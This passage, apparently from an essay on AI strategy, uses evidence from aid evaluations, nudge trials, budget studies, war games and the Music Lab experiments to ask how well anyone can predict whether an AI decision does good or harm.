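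But competition cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers also disagreed about speed when they had to assume that every project would be affected equally. Another reason is that people can agree on many of the practices without agreeing on how to apply them. One is that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Someone who would have paused in 2023 and someone who would not pause today can both agree with this, but they have to choose a side when asked whether AI should advance faster or slower.

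Testing a model before release takes time and money, but it seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe unless it gives people false confidence or helps a reckless rival. Faster progress, by contrast, has two large and opposite effects, and the experts disagree mostly about actions of that kind.

Developments since 2023 fit this pattern. The White House accord of September 2026 included outside auditors and board-level risk reviews, both of which resemble practices on GovAI's list. Lab leaders have also endorsed a slower pace but have not agreed on how much slower or how to enforce it.

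Specialists also disagree about priorities. In a February 2026 survey of 59 attendees at a summit on existential security, estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Forty-three wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Those who expected human-level AI soon leaned towards more work on preventing AI itself from taking over, while the others leaned towards less. These disagreements are mostly about where extra effort would do the most good, and someone can think a project deserves less money without thinking it does harm.

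### What war games can show about personality

Experts usually answer surveys separately, but the effect of a decision often depends on how other people react to it. War games are designed to capture these reactions by having people play the decision-makers. In Intelligence Rising, which Shahar Avin of Cambridge University developed with colleagues, small teams play governments and AI companies. They choose policies and research projects, negotiate with one another and respond to crises, while facilitators work out the consequences. The game is meant for people who make such decisions or may later.

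In 2024 the game's designers reviewed 43 sessions played over four years. Races between teams tended to make the situation unstable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and an unexpected crisis could dramatically change the course of a game. The same patterns recurred with different players, which suggests that the players' situation mattered more than their personalities. But the designers also wrote the rules, and a game that rewards the first team to build powerful AI will tend to produce a race regardless of who plays.

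War games may exaggerate how much personalities affect outcomes. One forceful person can dominate a small team, whereas a real chief executive has to deal with a board, investors, thousands of employees and the courts. Players can take a reckless gamble without losing their jobs or anyone's money, and some will do so because it makes the game more interesting. They also may never have gone through the competition that selects the heads of real labs. Even with identical players, two games could end differently because of the facilitators' judgements.

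War games are more useful for finding reactions that nobody has thought of. If OpenAI's directors had rehearsed dismissing Altman, with people playing him, the staff and Microsoft, someone might have suggested that Microsoft would offer to hire everyone. The directors would not have learned from the rehearsal how likely this was, but they could have asked Microsoft or the staff before voting.

To measure the effect of personality, researchers would have to keep the rules and starting conditions the same, assign players to roles at random, and run many games. Suppose 43 games are split about evenly between cautious and bold lab heads, and around 40 percent end in catastrophe. The catastrophe rates in the two groups would have to differ by about 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

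## Evidence from policy fields with many actors

Aid agencies and governments run similar programmes many times in different places, and researchers have measured how well the results in one place predict those in another. Nobody can repeat an AI decision this way, with different people in charge each time. If AI strategies are hard to judge because a few people decide so much, these programmes should be easy to judge, since no single head teacher or district nurse can change the outcome for a whole country.

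### How often one study predicts the next

An *impact evaluation* estimates what a programme changed, usually by comparing people who took part with similar people who did not. The economist Eva Vivalt founded the non-profit AidGrade to collect these studies. Its data cover 635 evaluations of 20 types of development programme, including school meals, deworming tablets and microfinance (small loans to poor people). In 474 of them, participants were chosen at random.

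Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found that the effects of the same type of programme varied a great deal. Collins, in *Generalisability*, reports that one study correctly predicts whether a similar study's effect is positive or negative only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Predictions of the size of the effect were typically wrong by about 249 percent.

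This does not mean that 39 percent of the programmes do harm. Suppose that 73 percent of the programmes of some type do good and 27 percent do harm. Two of them chosen at random have the same sign if both do good or both do harm, and the chance of that is

0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61.

A funder who knew from studies that this type usually helps would always predict a good result and be right 73 percent of the time. To do better, the funder would have to learn why the results differ.

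Vivalt (2019) presented an earlier version of the research, in which the figure was 67 percent, and attributed only 9 percent of the variation in results to sampling error, so larger samples would not have made the studies agree much more. Vivalt models the true effect in each new place as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. As in the earlier formula V = d + N, the chance that the programme does good in the next place depends only on how large μ is relative to τ. In the data, predictions of the effect's sign were right 98 percent of the time where average effects were large and varied little, and 53 percent where they were small and varied a lot.

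Some programmes are much more predictable than others. Vivalt could predict the sign of a programme's effect at least 90 percent of the time for bednets and malaria, conditional cash grants and school enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial training, the figure was barely above 50 percent. All of these programmes involve thousands of families and local staff, so the number of actors cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a net stops mosquitoes in much the same way everywhere, whereas the effect of a loan depends on what the borrower does with it.

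Mistakes about the sign are also less serious than the 61 percent suggests, because many of the effects are close to zero. According to an early draft of Vivalt's paper, quoted in the forum post *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, the next study after a clearly positive result was clearly positive 32 percent of the time, clearly negative 7 percent of the time, and too close to zero to tell the other 61 percent of the time. When the next result was clear, it was positive about four times in five.

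A participant in the comments on *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?* reports, however, that the economist Rachel Glennerster considers the problem much smaller and is not convinced by Vivalt's way of measuring it. Vivalt is reluctant to sum up the findings in one number, and different measures give different impressions. *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, Vivalt's summary of the early results, puts the median gap between a study's result and the average for its type of intervention at a little under 50 percent.

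Results also depend on who runs a programme. Vivalt found that government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for study size. In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues tested a scheme in which schools hired an extra teacher on a short contract. Pupils' test scores rose where a charity ran the scheme, but not where the government did. So even in primary education, whether a programme works can depend on which organisation runs it. The harm from the government's version, though, was limited to wasted money and effort, far short of a catastrophe.

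### Trials by government nudge units

In behavioural economics, a "nudge" is specifically a change that affects how people see a choice without removing any options or much altering what they stand to gain or lose. An example is a simpler email reminding soldiers to rejoin a savings plan. More than 200 teams around the world, often called nudge units, test such changes for governments.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, analysed 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, from the records of two of the largest American nudge units. One unit worked with federal agencies and the other mostly with cities. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17 percent. In a comparable set of 26 trials from academic journals, the average effect was 8.7 percentage points.

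About 70 percent of the gap came from selective publication. Researchers are less likely to write up a trial that shows no clear effect, and journals are less likely to publish it. The journal trials were also small, with a median of 484 people receiving each nudge, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. A small trial produces a clear result only if the effect is large or luck exaggerates it. Although the field had hundreds of experiments, someone who read only the journals would have expected an effect six times too large.

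But that reader would have been right about the sign of the average effect, since the government average is more than four standard errors above zero. The sign of any single nudge's effect is less certain. About three quarters of the government estimates in DellaVigna and Linos's supplement are positive. One nudge, a website redesigned to encourage people to apply for a seat on a city board, led to fewer applications. If exactly three quarters of the effects were positive, two chosen at random would have the same sign 63 percent of the time, hardly more often than in Vivalt's data. The units could therefore be confident that nudges help on average, but not that the next one would.

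A minority of trials also produced most of the benefit. An earlier version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), fits the results with two groups of trials. In 78 percent of trials the average effect is 0.34 points, and in the other 22 percent it is 5.1 points. The smaller group accounts for

(0.22 × 5.1) ÷ (0.22 × 5.1 + 0.78 × 0.34) = 81 percent

of the total. Unequal results are thus normal in a field with many actors. Here they cause little doubt about whether the work is worthwhile, because the large effects were mostly good.

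DellaVigna and Linos also asked 237 people, mostly academics and practitioners, to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median prediction was 5 percentage points among researchers who had never run a field experiment, 3.5 among those who had run at least five, and 1.95 among staff of nudge units. The nudge unit staff, who regularly saw their own results, were closest to the actual average. This may be partly because they knew which nudges governments allow, but their accuracy fits the idea that feedback improves judgement.

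### What these fields have that AI strategy lacks

The most obvious advantage of having many actors is repetition. The effects in the nudge trials had a standard deviation of roughly 3.4 points, so a single trial is a poor guide to the average. But about 24 trials are enough to put an average of 1.4 points two standard errors above zero, whereas the heavy-tailed example needed about 83,000 projects. With many trials, researchers can also study why results differ, as *Scaling Nudges* (2025) does with 123 trials and a set of large experiments on Covid-19 vaccination.

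Each trial also had a comparison group. A city testing a new letter about sewer bills can compare how many people pay after receiving it with how many pay after receiving the old one. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI has no such comparison, so people who disagree about the grant have to imagine what would have happened without it.

These trials also produce results quickly. Some counted clicks on the day an email went out, and even a trial on returning to college might take only six months. By contrast, California's governor vetoed SB 1047 more than two years ago, and people still disagree about whether the veto made AI safer.

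Finally, the harm a bad letter can do is limited. If 17 percent of people would have signed up without a letter, the worst possible letter lowers sign-ups by 17 percentage points, and the city can then stop sending it. But a mistake in training or releasing a very powerful AI system might be impossible to reverse.

But the contrast is partly due to the questions researchers choose to ask. A nudge unit measures how many residents sign up for automatic payment, not whether it makes them better off ten years later. Vivalt's 90 percent for bednets concerns malaria, whereas Greaves's doubts about bednets concern the size of the population generations from now. An AI funder could also answer a narrower question, such as how many graduates of a safety course take jobs at frontier labs, but people disagree about whether taking those jobs is good. If aid specialists had to trace every effect of a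 bednet into the distant future, they might be just as unsure whether bednets help or harm overall.

### Budgets that jump

Thousands of people influence a national budget, including legislators, officials, lobbyists and voters. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found many tiny yearly changes in spending and a few enormous ones in European and North American democracies. If the efforts of everyone involved simply averaged out, the changes would instead follow something like a bell curve.

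Their explanation, *punctuated equilibrium theory*, is that politicians can attend to only a few problems at once, so they leave most spending almost unchanged even as circumstances change. When a neglected problem becomes urgent, they have to make up for years of missed adjustments in one go. A campaigner might therefore press for more spending on flood defences for ten years without success, then see the budget double after a flood.

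Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017), in *Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes*, asked whether concentrated power makes jumps in spending larger or smaller. Autocrats need fewer people's consent, so they might adjust spending promptly and avoid large corrections. But democracies have a free press and elections, so their leaders might hear about problems sooner. Baumgartner and colleagues compared periods of greater and lesser freedom within the same country, using a measure called L-kurtosis. A bell curve scores 0.123, and the score rises towards 1 as more changes are either tiny or enormous and fewer are moderate.

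| Country | Period | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Partly free (1998–2003) | 0.446 |
| Russia | Not free (2004–2006, 2010–2014) | 0.515 |
| Turkey | Free (1973–1978) | 0.657 |
| Turkey | Partly free (1970–1972, 1979–2004) | 0.706 |
| Malta | British rule (to 1921) | 0.652 |
| Malta | Colonial self-government (1922–1936) | 0.569 |
| Malta | Independent (2001–2011) | 0.499 |

In each country, and in Brazil, spending jumped less in the freer periods. This supports the view that concentrating power makes policy more erratic, although Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the difference to the information leaders receive, not to their personalities. An AI lab whose staff are afraid to report problems might also make erratic policy.

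The differences between countries are larger than those within them. Turkey's budget was more erratic when Turkey was free than Russia's was when Russia was not free. Every score is also far above a bell curve's, so having many participants did not produce smooth change anywhere. Requiring more people to agree can even make the jumps more extreme. Baumgartner (2009) and others found that, within each country, changes were more extreme in the institutions where decisions were harder to make.

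The budget jumps are still mild compared with the extremes people fear from AI. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, re-examined 204 changes in American federal spending that earlier researchers had described as a power law. He could not rule out a power law, but other heavy-tailed distributions fitted about as well. His estimated exponents ranged from 4.8 to 7.8, well above 3, the threshold for finite variance. The data show that having many participants does not guarantee small, predictable effects, but they measure only how much spending changed, not whether a jump did good or harm.

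### When many people copy one another

In a 1989 article, the economist Brian Arthur showed how a crowd can magnify the effect of one person's choice. In his model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for example because there are more repairers and accessories. Arthur called this *increasing returns*.

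Suppose that buyers choose between two technologies, A and B, that each buyer's own preference is worth 2.5 points, and that every previous user of a technology adds 1 point to its value. Once A is three users ahead, even a buyer who prefers B will choose A, because a lead of 3 outweighs a preference of 2.5. Everyone after that also chooses A. On average, it takes nine buyers for one technology to gain a three-user lead.

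Before anyone has bought, A and B each have a 50 percent chance of taking over the market. If the first buyer chooses A, A's chance rises to 67 percent, and if the buyer chooses B, A's chance falls to 33 percent. Bribing the first buyer to switch from B to A would therefore double A's chance of winning, even if a million buyers came later. If previous users added nothing to a technology's value, the same bribe would change one sale in a million.

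The bribe does good if A is the better technology in the long run and harm if B is, and it may be hard to tell so early which is better. In one of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first user and 20 after 100 people have adopted it, while B starts at 4 and reaches 34. Every buyer chooses A, although they would eventually have been better off if enough of them had chosen B. Arthur also showed that early accidents average out if each technology becomes less attractive as more people use it. In his model, then, the market's predictability depends on how buyers affect one another, and adding more buyers does not make it more predictable.

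Historical examples of this are disputed. The economic historian Paul David argued that early luck had left typists with an inferior keyboard, QWERTY, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found little good evidence that the main alternative was faster. Experiments can settle such questions better because researchers can run the same process more than once.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran an experiment in 2006 with a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were each placed in one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between them came from chance and copying.

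Popular songs became more popular in these worlds than among people choosing independently, and it was harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. The song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in the independent group, but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the independent group's top five had only about a 50 percent chance of reaching the top five in a given world. Still, the best songs rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well.

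Each world had roughly 700 participants, and nobody had formal power over the others. If their influence had been equal, the concentration index would have been about 0.0014. Copying made the first participants more influential than the rest, but only because they happened to arrive first. The same can happen in a field with thousands of independent organisations if they look to the first few for guidance.

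In 2008 Salganik and Watts tested whether making a song look popular could make it popular. In their second experiment, which had 12,207 participants, they let the songs build up a ranking and then reversed the download counts in some "worlds" (separate copies of the market), so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real as newcomers followed it. But the very best songs climbed back over time, and people in the reversed worlds downloaded fewer songs overall. A small early intervention therefore did lasting harm to a market with thousands of participants, though some of the harm faded.

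Outside the laboratory, early advantages often have limited effects. Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues gave money to randomly chosen projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that had not yet attracted a donor. About 70 percent of them later received other donations, compared with 39 percent of similar projects that the researchers did not fund. Early success also helped in experiments with product reviews, Wikipedia awards and online petitions. But larger head starts brought little further benefit, so success did not keep reinforcing itself as it does in Arthur's model.

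Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some of about 101,000 comments on a news site a false positive or negative vote. A false positive vote raised a comment's final score by an average of 25 percent, while other readers cancelled out the false negative votes. Here too, someone who knew only that the site had thousands of users could not have predicted that the crowd would magnify one kind of mistake and correct the other.

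### Number, independence, repetition and limits on harm

AI strategy differs from a nudge trial in at least four ways, and a simple comparison between the two cannot show which one makes the sign harder to know. Other fields differ in only some of these ways:

| Field | Decision-makers | Do they act independently? | Can people repeat the action? | Is the harm limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge trials | Many | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
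| Aid programmes | Many | Partly | Yes | Usually |
| Music Lab | Many | No | Yes, in separate worlds | Yes |
| Sports coaching | One per team | Mostly | Every season | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Few | Partly | Rarely | Perhaps not |

Independence can fail even when millions of people make the decision. From the 1950s to the late 1980s, many doctors and childcare books told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Parents each made their own decision, but they relied on the same wrong advice. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a proper review of the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 50,000 infant deaths in Europe, the United States and Australasia. The large number of parents did not make their errors average out, just as a thousand actors with a correlation of 0.2 averaged out no better than five independent ones. Researchers eventually found the mistake because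 they could compare large numbers of babies who slept in different positions.

Repetition can make up for having few actors. In the example of advice to five AI decision-makers, the average effect was +0.1, but the advice did harm 43 percent of the time. Suppose a funder gives 100 separate pieces of advice, and the actors respond afresh each time. The standard deviation of the average effect falls from 0.53 to 0.053, and the advice as a whole does harm only 3 percent of the time. If the actors respond the same way every time, the effects don't cancel out, but the funder soon learns how they respond and can stop if the advice does harm. Sports teams already benefit from repetition, which let Berry and Fowler identify a few good coaches after enough seasons.

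Some decisions about AI recur. For example, Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to each new frontier model, so the company will be able to observe several waits. But each will involve a different model and different competitors, and there will be no comparison group.

Limits on harm matter most when many people can act. Suppose that advice has a total average effect of +0.1 before counting disasters, however many actors receive it, and that each actor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000. With five actors, the chance of a disaster is 0.005 percent, and the average effect including disasters is +0.05. With a thousand actors, the chance is about 1 percent, and the average effect is about −10. If a limit on harm reduced the disaster to −5, the average effect with a thousand actors would be +0.05.
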